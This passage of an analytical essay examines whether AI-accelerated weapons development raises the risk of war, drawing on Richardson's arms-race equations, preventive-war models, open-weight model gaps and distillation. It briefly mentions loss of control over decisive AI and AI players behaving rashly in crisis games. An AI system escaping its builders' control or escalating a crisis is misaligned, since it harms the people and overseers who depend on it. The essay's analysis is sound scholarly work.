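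Aschenbrenner thinks a military lead gained through AI could let a country destroy an enemy's nuclear deterrent. Better sensors might find submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of mouse-sized drones might sabotage them, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. But the attack would have to stop nearly every missile. If a country has 200 well-hidden missiles and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, two will survive on average, and the chance that none survives is only 13 percent. Even at 99.9 percent, there is nearly one chance in five that at least one survives. These figures assume that each attack succeeds or fails independently. In practice, a single mistake about how the drones would perform could save dozens of missiles at once, and the attacker couldn't rehearse against the real ones.

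The leader would also need to build its new weapons in quantity before the rival caught up. It takes years to build a factory and fill an arsenal, so a rival that was three or seven months behind would have similar designs long before the leader had enough weapons. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would build the factories. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also predicts that robots will eventually build more robots and factories without human help, but expects this to start relatively gradually, because people would have to help make the first robots and factories.

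A lead of a few months would be easiest to use for hacking, because hacking needs no factories. It is Aschenbrenner's first example of how such a short lead might be decisive, but the attack would have to disable nuclear forces as well as conventional ones. A government that expected the attack could disconnect systems or go back to older equipment.

A rival might also act before the leading country had finished its project. Katzke and Futerman assume, for the sake of argument, that AI would give a decisive advantage, and ask what a nuclear-armed rival would do if it believed this too. Chinese leaders who expected an American project to end their ability to retaliate would see it as a threat to their country's survival. They might hack data centres and chip factories, or strike them with conventional missiles or even tactical nuclear weapons, hoping to keep the war limited.

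Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the leader to avoid this danger. Its rivals might not realise what was at stake, but the argument for racing assumes that states understand the stakes. The leader might keep the project secret, which they think is probably impossible at the necessary scale. Or the rivals might believe they could still win, but then they would have to be close behind, so the leader couldn't be sure of winning either. They add that AI capable of defeating a superpower would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control.

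Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which both sides would rather hold back together and race only because each expects the other to. (In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does.) Reliable inspections could therefore solve the problem. Aschenbrenner calls a treaty "fanciful" because breaking it would be easy and rewarding. His alternative, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, is to offer China a deal once the United States is clearly going to win, partly to avoid last-minute attempts at sabotage. But China might well attempt sabotage earlier, when it would have a better chance of working.

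### How fast the AI spreads

Open-weight models limit how far any state can fall behind the best public AI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the score of each major open-weight model. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

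The gap depends partly on when it is measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it had widened by a day every day since. Other major open-weight models since 2024 were mostly two to six months behind when they were released. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index of general ability, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

The gap seems to be wider in cybersecurity, which is closer to military work. In October 2026 the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July that the gap in offensive cyber tasks was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

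Public tests may overstate the abilities of open-weight models, since developers can train for them. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Private tests are probably the better guide to weapons research, which consists largely of unpublished problems. At a speed-up of 10, a ten-month gap would equal a little over eight years of research at the pace without AI.

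A model that lags behind the best may still be good enough for some attacks. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 broke into six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying fixes that had not yet reached users. An attacker who can already get in gains little from a model that could do it sooner or more elegantly. A gap of a few months could matter more in a contest between a submarine and a sensor, where each side needs to be better than the other.

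### Learning from a rival's model

Companies can also narrow the gap without stealing a better model's weights, by training their own models on its answers, a method called distillation. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The developer can also use the strong model to write practice problems, remove errors from training data, or grade the weaker model's answers.

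Anthropic reports that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in this way. One outside estimate puts these exchanges at 150 to 400 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. Even a third of that would be roughly 8 to 20 times the 6.4 billion tokens DeepSeek is thought to have used for one important stage of training its R1 model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

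It is much harder to say how many months this saves. CNAS notes that a proper test would mean training the same large model twice, once with the copied answers and once without, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Elbaum (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that distillation probably accounts for much of China's progress, because Chinese companies can't afford the computing needed to discover everything themselves.

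In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) disputes the view that Chinese companies depend on distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. After American companies tightened their defences against it, Chinese companies released no flagship models for about two months, and critics took this as proof of dependence. Moonshot ended the lull in October with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a clear improvement. It had attributed the performance of the previous version, K3, to its own design changes. The new release is evidence against the claim that Chinese progress is all copying, but Moonshot could still have used answers it collected earlier, so the release doesn't show that copying made no difference.

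Military users get some of the benefit of distillation. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reviews dozens of Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 and describes distilled models in military and public security applications. Elbaum worries that a rival may copy a new commercial model before the Pentagon finishes integrating it into its own systems. In that case, the American lead in AI would end before it produced any lead in weapons.

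### What rivals cannot download

All these estimates compare public models. Raschka notes that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. If a government could use such a model six months before its release, a public gap of three months would become nine, and rivals couldn't distil a model they had no access to. But Chinese companies also use their models privately before releasing them, which cancels out some of the extra time, and theft could remove the rest. Aschenbrenner himself warned in 2024 that China would steal the best algorithms, or even finished models, unless American companies greatly improved their security.

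Chips are a better reason to expect a lasting lead. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. If both countries had the same model, the United States could therefore run about seven times as many copies. If this made American weapons research ten times faster and Chinese research five times faster, the American lead would grow each year by five years of progress at the pre-AI pace, for as long as the difference lasted.

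Seven times as many copies wouldn't make research seven times faster, however, because the copies would duplicate some of each other's work, as MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for. A government can also reserve chips for weapons research while companies elsewhere use most of theirs to serve customers. China's tenth of the world's capacity might be plenty for designing missiles, especially if the engineers then have to wait for a test range. The imbalance would matter most in fields where more computing directly produces better results, such as searching for software flaws.

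Secret data may be another lasting advantage. Elbaum argues that once rival armies have similar models, the side with fresher and more specific military data will have the better one. A rival can't extract records of failed engine tests or an enemy's latest radar signals from a commercial model that wasn't trained on them. It would have to collect its own data or steal it. The United States doesn't have all the useful data. Russia and Ukraine have years of records from the drone war that neither the United States nor China could produce in peacetime.

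### When it pays to hold a weapon back

The political scientist Leo Blanken and the economist Jason Lepore developed a model in which the leader in a technology can do best by not using it. Fielding a weapon gives the leader an initial advantage, but it also shows rivals what is possible and helps them copy it. A state that is already comfortably ahead gains little from fielding the weapon and could lose much of its lead. It may do better to finish the research quietly and field the weapon only when a rival starts to catch up.

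In a simplified model, a new weapon benefits its inventor by *g* a year until rivals copy it after *D* years. From then on, the inventor is worse off by *h* a year than if nobody had the weapon, because its older forces count for less. Over *T* years, fielding the weapon leaves the inventor better off if *gD* is greater than *h*(*T* − *D*). If *g* is 3, *h* is 1 and *T* is 20, that requires copying to take more than five years. With a ten-year delay the inventor gains 30 and loses 10, but with a three-year delay it gains 9 and loses 17.

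Faster copying therefore strengthens the case for holding weapons back. But if AI also makes weapons obsolete sooner, *T* shrinks along with *D*, and if both shrink in proportion, the answer stays the same. Holding back also fails if the rival is about to invent the weapon anyway, because the inventor gives up the early gain and still suffers the later loss. Such near-simultaneous invention is more likely when both sides have similar AI.

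*America Needs a New 'Dreadnought Strategy'* (Blanken, Lepore and Rodriguez, 2017) gives British submarines as an example. Britain had the strongest surface fleet in the world, and submarines were a cheap way to threaten it. In 1901 Sir Arthur Wilson, the admiral in charge of naval equipment, said that the navy had examined each promising design and then quietly dropped it, including one that had passed its experiments around 1879. Wilson believed this practice had delayed the submarine by about twenty years. Britain changed its policy once Germany began building a large fleet, and it entered the First World War with more submarines than Germany.

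Wilson probably overestimated the policy's effect, since British reluctance had not stopped foreign inventors. France launched a working submarine, the *Gymnote*, in 1888, and the first submarines the Royal Navy ordered, in 1900, were of an American design. Britain did catch up quickly, though, so it lost little by waiting. The RAF delayed using Window because of a similar fear of imitation.

Blanken thinks the United States made the opposite mistake with the F-22 and F-35. It developed both in the 1990s, when no country could challenge its air force, and so gave China something to copy. But China did not field a stealth fighter until twelve years after the F-22 entered service, and a lead that long is a reason to develop such aircraft. Blanken's argument would be stronger for small drones, which rivals can copy in weeks.

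Chinese open-weight models are only a few months behind, so the United States does not have a big enough lead in AI for much restraint to be the best choice under the model. Holding AI back would also be harder for a government than dropping a submarine was for the Admiralty, because private companies build the best models and earn money by releasing them. Elbaum suggests paying them to wait. Pentagon staff inside the companies would watch for major advances, and the armed forces would then get exclusive use of a new model for some months before its release. An American executive order already provides for government access up to 30 days early. If AI made research ten times faster, that would be worth at most ten months of research at the old pace.

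## Whether faster arms races are more likely to end in war

Premise 4 is that wars become more likely when new weapons replace old ones faster. In the best-known mathematical model of arms races, developed by the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, speed alone does not make a race escalate out of control.

### Richardson's equations

Richardson had each state's arms rise and fall in response to the other's:

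*dx/dt* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

*dy/dt* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

Here *x* and *y* are the two states' levels of arms, and *dx/dt* and *dy/dt* are their rates of change. The coefficients *k* and *l* measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms, while *a* and *b* measure restraint from the fatigue and expense of maintaining existing forces. The constants *g* and *h* are grievances, which make a state arm even against a disarmed neighbour, and they are negative for a contented state. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* explains that the race settles at a steady level if *ab* is greater than *kl*, but has no stable resting point if *kl* is greater.

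If two identical states have *k* and *l* at 0.2 a year, *a* and *b* at 0.3, and *g* and *h* at 10 units of arms a year, then *ab* is 0.09 and *kl* is 0.04, so the race settles at 100 units each. The remaining distance to that level halves about every seven years. If every rate becomes ten times larger, *ab* is 9 and *kl* is 4. The race still settles at 100 units each, but the remaining distance halves every eight months. Multiplying every rate by *s* multiplies both *ab* and *kl* by *s*², so the larger of the two stays larger.

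The outcome changes if the reactions alone speed up. Doubling *k* and *l* to 0.4 raises *kl* to 0.16, and both arsenals then grow without limit. AI could have this effect by helping each state spot and answer the other's weapons faster while legislatures still vote on budgets once a year. It could also weaken restraint by making weapons cheaper, because a given force would then be less of a burden and *a* and *b* would fall. With *k* and *l* still at 0.2, *a* and *b* would only have to drop from 0.3 to below 0.2 for the arsenals to grow without limit.

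Speeding up an arms race that is already unstable also makes it get worse faster. Richardson tested his equations on the defence budgets of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. By his estimate, goodwill between the two alliances would have offset about £195 million of spending a year. Together they spent £199 million in 1909 and £289 million in 1913, and the excess over £195 million roughly doubled every year. At ten times the speed, that four-year increase would have taken about five months.

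The fit was very close, but Richardson had only four data points. In *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (2020), Smith points out that pressures inside each country could produce the same curve without either side reacting to the other. Statistical studies have found little evidence that military spending follows such stable equations. India and Pakistan fitted better than most from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

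Smith also warns that a stable arms race is not the same as a stable peace. Richardson's equations contain no term for war, and he only supposed that runaway growth in arms could lead to it. He said the equations showed "what people would do if they did not stop to think", so faster weapons development would be most dangerous if it left governments less time to think.

### When decisions lag behind weapons

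*Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (Faria and Martynyuk, 2026) assumes that states react to past arms levels, because intelligence work, parliamentary debates and factory construction all take time. It proves that *ab* > *kl* is then not enough for stability, and that the delay must also stay below a threshold. An earlier researcher had set that threshold three times too high.

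For two identical states, the threshold is π/(2(*a* + *k*)). With *a* at 0.3 and *k* at 0.2, it is about 3.1 years, so the states can still reach a steady level with a two-year delay. If every rate becomes ten times faster, the threshold falls to just under four months. With the same two-year delay, the states would never reach a steady level. The lead would swing from one side to the other, by more each time, as each state in turn built too much and cut back too late.

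Faria and Martynyuk infer that beyond some reaction time "peace is impossible, even if both sides desire it". This goes too far, because their equations describe arms, not wars. The result also depends on each state reacting late to its own arms as well as to its rival's. If each state adjusted to its own arms immediately and was late only in learning about its rival's, *ab* > *kl* would again be enough for stability, however long the delay.

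Governments often show restraint late, though. They sign contracts years ahead and find them hard to cancel, and the United States kept deploying missiles with multiple warheads after the reason for them had gone. AI could speed up some of the work that precedes a decision, such as searching satellite photographs or estimating the cost of alternatives. It would do less to speed up the decision itself when cabinet members disagree or ministers want to see what the rival does next.

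### Arms talks and weapons cycles

Negotiation is another form of restraint, and it has usually taken years.

| Agreement | Talks began | Signed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | November 1921 | February 1922 | 3 months |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | August 1963 | 4 years 9 months |
| SALT I, including the 1972 missile defence treaty | November 1969 | May 1972 | 2 years 6 months |
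| SALT II | November 1972 | June 1979 | 6 years 7 months |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | November 1981 | December 1987 | 6 years |
| START I | June 1982 | July 1991 | 9 years |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | January 1994 | September 1996 | 2 years 8 months |
| New START | May 2009 | April 2010 | 11 months |

Half of these agreements took more than four and a half years, and the list leaves out talks that failed. Negotiations on troop numbers in central Europe ran from 1973 to 1989 without producing a treaty.

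Most of these talks were still shorter than the eleven years a major American weapon takes. Even if AI cut that to six or seven years, diplomats would often have time to limit the weapon before it entered service, provided they started early enough. They started too late with multiple warheads. The United States first tested them on 16 August 1968. Four days later the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia, and President Johnson put off the arms talks he had been about to announce. The talks began fifteen months later, a delay that better drafting or analysis would not have prevented. The first missiles with multiple warheads entered service the following year.

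No treaty could keep up with weapons that change every few weeks, as drone radios do in Ukraine. An agreement would have to limit something that changes slowly, such as the number of launchers or the targets that states may attack. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, which took years to build, and the naval powers then competed by building cruisers.

Fujimoto and Benz note a similar problem with AI itself, which may have advanced by the time negotiators finish. Verification is even harder. Inspectors under the 1987 treaty measured neutrons from the warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable measurement that would show what a military AI system might do. For now, they favour confidence-building measures, in which states share information about their work without agreeing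 to limits.

### Test bans and simulation

A nuclear test ban slows warhead design because designers use the results of test explosions to correct their calculations of how a warhead will behave. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty only moved most testing underground, where the superpowers continued it for decades. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. It has never entered into force, but between its signing and the end of 2025 only India, Pakistan and North Korea openly tested weapons.

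Without tests, designers can still change a warhead, but they have good reason to stay close to designs that have already worked. In 2007 the US government chose between two designs for a replacement warhead, which Congress later refused to fund. The government preferred Lawrence Livermore's design, partly because it was closer to one the laboratory had tested underground.

AI simulation would weaken this brake, but probably not remove it. A model trained on old tests and detailed calculations could search thousands of variations on a known warhead. It would be least reliable for a radically new design, and a test ban prevents anyone from collecting the explosive data that would improve it. The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests before it stopped in 1992, while China carried out 45 and North Korea six. If the simulations' reliability depends on old test data, AI would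 help the United States more than China, and China more than North Korea.

The United States evidently means to exploit this advantage, since Williams expects the Genesis Mission to use the government's classified data to improve warhead designs. Seismometers can detect an underground explosion thousands of kilometres away, but outsiders cannot detect a simulation. A test ban would therefore remain easy to verify but do less to stop countries from improving their warheads. Its main remaining value might be that generals and presidents hesitate to rely on a design that has never been detonated.

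### Preventive war

A state that expects to grow weaker may prefer to fight now. In *Arms Diffusion and War*, Bas and Coe (2012) model two states bargaining when only one has a new weapon and, each year, there is some chance that the other will get it. Once the second state has the weapon, it will demand a better deal, and it can't credibly promise not to. Bas and Coe find that war is more likely when the expected shift in power is large, likely and durable.

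Their condition for war can be written as

*λ* × *δ*/(1 − *δ*) × (*S* − *C*) > 1 − *p* + *c*

*p* is the leader's chance of winning a war today, and *S* is how much that chance will fall once the rival has the weapon. *C* is the two sides' combined losses from a war and *c* is the leader's share of those losses, both as a fraction of what they are disputing. *λ* is the yearly chance that the rival gets the weapon, and *δ* is how much the leader values next year compared with this one. If *S* is smaller than *C*, the left side is negative and war is never worthwhile for the leader, however soon the rival will catch up.

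Suppose the leader would win a war 90 percent of the time now and 50 percent once the rival has the weapon, war costs each side a tenth of the stake, and *δ* is 0.9. The leader then attacks if the rival's chance of getting the weapon is above 11 percent a year, or an average wait of less than nine years. If AI cut the expected wait from twelve years to six, it would turn a peaceful rivalry into a war. This is the clearest theoretical support for premise 4.

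But in the model, the shift is permanent. If AI also makes weapons obsolete sooner, the rival's gain won't last. A shift that takes 20 points of bargaining power from the leader for fifteen years does about as much harm as one that takes 60 points for five years. If AI tripled the 20-point shift but cut its duration to three years, the harm would fall by 40 percent. The leader could also expect another chance to move ahead soon, which is a reason to wait. Nobody knows whether AI would increase the size of shifts by more than it shortened them.

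How long an advantage lasts matters much less if even a short one can bring permanent gains. In the early nineteenth century, Māori tribes in northern New Zealand bought muskets from European traders before the southern tribes could. The northern tribes attacked those without muskets and killed, enslaved or drove out many of their people. By some estimates, the Musket Wars reduced the Māori population by more than a quarter over almost thirty years. Bas and Coe argue that the northern tribes attacked because they expected their advantage to disappear. Their fear of armed neighbours is hard to separate from the temptation to exploit that advantage, since both were reasons to attack before it disappeared.

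Modern armies can't always move that quickly. The coalition against Iraq spent more than five months getting into position before it began bombing in January 1991, so a lead of three months would have run out before the war started. A state could use a short lead in attack software or missiles much faster, because these are already in place.

Bas and Coe also find reasons why rapid change might not lead to war. Fighting is expensive, so a state prefers to wait until its rival is about to acquire a new weapon, and may wait too long. They suggest this helps to explain why President Truman did not attack the Soviet Union before it had the bomb, since American intelligence did not expect a Soviet bomb until about 1953. Some historians instead point to the weakness of American forces in Europe or to moral objections, and Bas and Coe concede that their model can't show which explanation is right.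 By the same logic, a state that develops weapons mostly in simulation gives its rival no obvious last moment to attack, though the rival may get a worse surprise later.

Uncertainty about which technology comes next also makes peace more likely in their model, because most new weapons change the balance only a little. War is more likely when everybody can see that a decisive weapon is coming. They suggest that fear of a coming nuclear weapon may have contributed to the 1967 war between Israel and Egypt before either side had one it could deliver, although historians dispute this. A widely shared belief that superintelligence will soon decide everything would create a similar danger, while a steady stream of better drones and radars looks safer.

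### The missile gap

Governments act on their beliefs about a rival's progress, and those beliefs can be badly wrong. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. A year later, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 100 such missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting that Soviet factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

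The missile gap was in America's favour. Satellites began returning photographs of the Soviet Union in August 1960, and by September 1961 the estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. Most later accounts put the true number of operational missiles at about four. The analysts had worked out what Soviet industry could build, but the Soviet leaders had chosen to wait for a better missile.

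The mistaken American belief that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles did not cause a war, but it led the United States to speed up its own missile programmes and eventually put 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos. In October 1961 the Pentagon announced that American forces were far superior. Many historians think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba the following year partly to make up for Soviet inferiority, which led to the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War.

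AI could make this kind of overestimate larger. If design and production become ten times faster, the number of weapons a rival could build in a year rises far above the number it is likely to build, and a cautious planner prepares for the larger number. Photographs corrected the error about Soviet missiles, but they would not show how good a rival's software is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that even the tests developers use to measure AI are imprecise, so two governments could each go to war expecting to win. It also raises the possibility that one side has secretly hacked the other's systems.

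### What happened after past arms races

Huntington thought qualitative races were safer for social as well as military reasons. A quantitative race requires ever more soldiers and money from the whole population, until leaders feel they have to end it by agreement or by war. A qualitative race is mainly a contest between small groups of engineers, and it need not cost more each year. On this view, AI would make races safer if it led states to compete through better designs instead of larger armies.

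Huntington's evidence was thin. He listed thirteen races since 1840, of which five led directly to war, four of them to the Second World War. He counted the Anglo-German naval race, with its rapid changes in battleship design, as having ended peacefully in 1912, two years before Britain and Germany went to war. The air race between the same countries in the 1930s also doesn't fit his theory, because both replaced biplanes with fast monoplanes within a few years and the race ended in war.

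Wallace's 1979 study seemed to show that disputes were far more likely to end in war if they came during an arms race. He examined 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. Of the 28 that came during an arms race, 23 (82 percent) became wars, compared with three of the other 71 (4 percent).

Critics soon pointed out that Wallace had split each large war into pairs of countries, so most of his cases of war came from the two world wars. He had also multiplied the two states' growth rates together, so a very rapid build-up by one state could count as a race even if the other had hardly responded. In 1983 the political scientist Paul Diehl combined the linked disputes and counted a build-up as mutual only if both states had increased military spending by at least 8 percent a year for three years. Only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, and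 ten of the thirteen wars in Diehl's sample had followed no such build-up.

Most later researchers took a position between these two views. Susan Sample found that disputes were more likely to become wars when both sides had been building up their forces, but that the link was much weaker once states had nuclear weapons. Other studies found that arms races tend to occur between long-standing rivals with disputed borders, who are more likely to fight anyway. A state may also arm because it already expects a war, in which case the build-up would be a warning sign rather than a cause.

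Arms races are not necessary for war either. Richardson found that historians mentioned an arms race in connection with only 10 of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929. He thought the danger depended more on whether a race was accelerating than on how fast it was going, but most later studies measured only yearly growth.

A more basic limitation of these studies for premise 4 is that they measure spending, not how often new weapons replaced old ones. A study based on budgets could therefore miss a race like the one over the Dreadnought. A proper test would record how quickly each pair of rivals changed its main weapons, then check whether disputes between the faster pairs became wars more often. The dates Hariri and Wingender collected would make this test possible for land and air weapons.

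Hariri and Wingender found that in 103 wars between 1816 and 2007, attackers won 89 percent of the time with better arms and 50 percent with worse arms. This finding is about who wins once a war has begun. Part of the gap reflects other strengths, since it fell from 39 percentage points to 22 after they allowed for industrial and military resources and for democracy. The figures also cover only wars that happened, and a state with better weapons but a poor chance of winning would probably not have attacked.

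Even a 22-point gap would matter to a government deciding whether to use an advantage while it lasts. But the figures don't show that better weapons make a state more likely to attack, because they don't include a comparison with states that had better weapons and stayed at peace.

### The arguments in 2026

Some people expect AI to produce the quantitative kind of race as well. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition*, Nimra Javed argues that AI finds targets faster than armies can attack them, so states will want more missiles and drones. The United States struck 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of its war with Iran, and the Navy then asked for a 1,200 percent increase in Tomahawk missile production. Javed acknowledges there is no evidence AI caused the higher demand. A country might use that many missiles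 in any large war.

Javed is more worried about states with small nuclear arsenals. If AI makes mobile launchers easier to find, such a state can't tell how many launchers and decoys would be enough, and may keep building. In Richardson's terms, *k* rises because each state now reacts to both its rival's weapons and its rival's ability to find targets. A promise not to use AI against nuclear forces would help, but Javed concedes that it would be hard to check whether states were keeping it.

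*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that fear of being overtaken, even if unjustified, could make states quick to strike in a crisis. But it gives several reasons to doubt that preventive war would follow. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. An attack on a rival's data centres might not stop its programme, and both leading countries in AI have nuclear weapons. The danger would rise if one side could see that the other's AI was improving itself rapidly. Even then, leaders who attacked to prevent a possible defeat would risk immediate nuclear war.

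AI might also give governments better information. It could help to monitor arms agreements and might judge a crisis more calmly than frightened people do, though the behaviour of the AI players in Payne's crisis games gives little reason to expect such calm. Kempkey and colleagues think that smaller wars will probably speed up competition in military AI, but that the effect on war between great powers depends partly on whether the new weapons favour attackers or defenders. So far, drones in Ukraine have mostly favoured defenders. Kempkey and colleagues also think the superpowers avoided direct war partly because their leaders had hours to decide in a crisis, and AI could reduce that time.

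Williams, by contrast, claims that a quick American response would discourage rivals from building novel nuclear weapons. Suppose a new weapon costs a rival 20 and is worth 5 a year until the Americans counter it. The weapon is worth building if that takes ten years, because the rival gains 50, but not if it takes three, because the rival gains only 15. The argument is weaker if AI also makes the rival's weapon cheaper. If the weapon cost 10, it would be worth building even if the Americans countered it in three years.

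For the argument to hold, the United States must also be able to respond that fast, but slow warhead development and the shortage of plutonium pits still prevent it. Rivals also sometimes build new weapons for reasons other than getting ahead. Russia presented its hypersonic glider as a way to get past American missile defences and keep its ability to retaliate. A faster American response would not remove that motive, and might strengthen it.

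A rival would also have to believe that the United States would use its speed only to respond. The same laboratories and factories could produce a new weapon just as quickly without provocation. Williams writes that his agency's leaders already want to devise "prompt, precise, and proportional weapons" beyond those now planned, soon enough to influence adversaries' decisions. A Russian or Chinese planner could reasonably read that as a plan to develop new weapons first.
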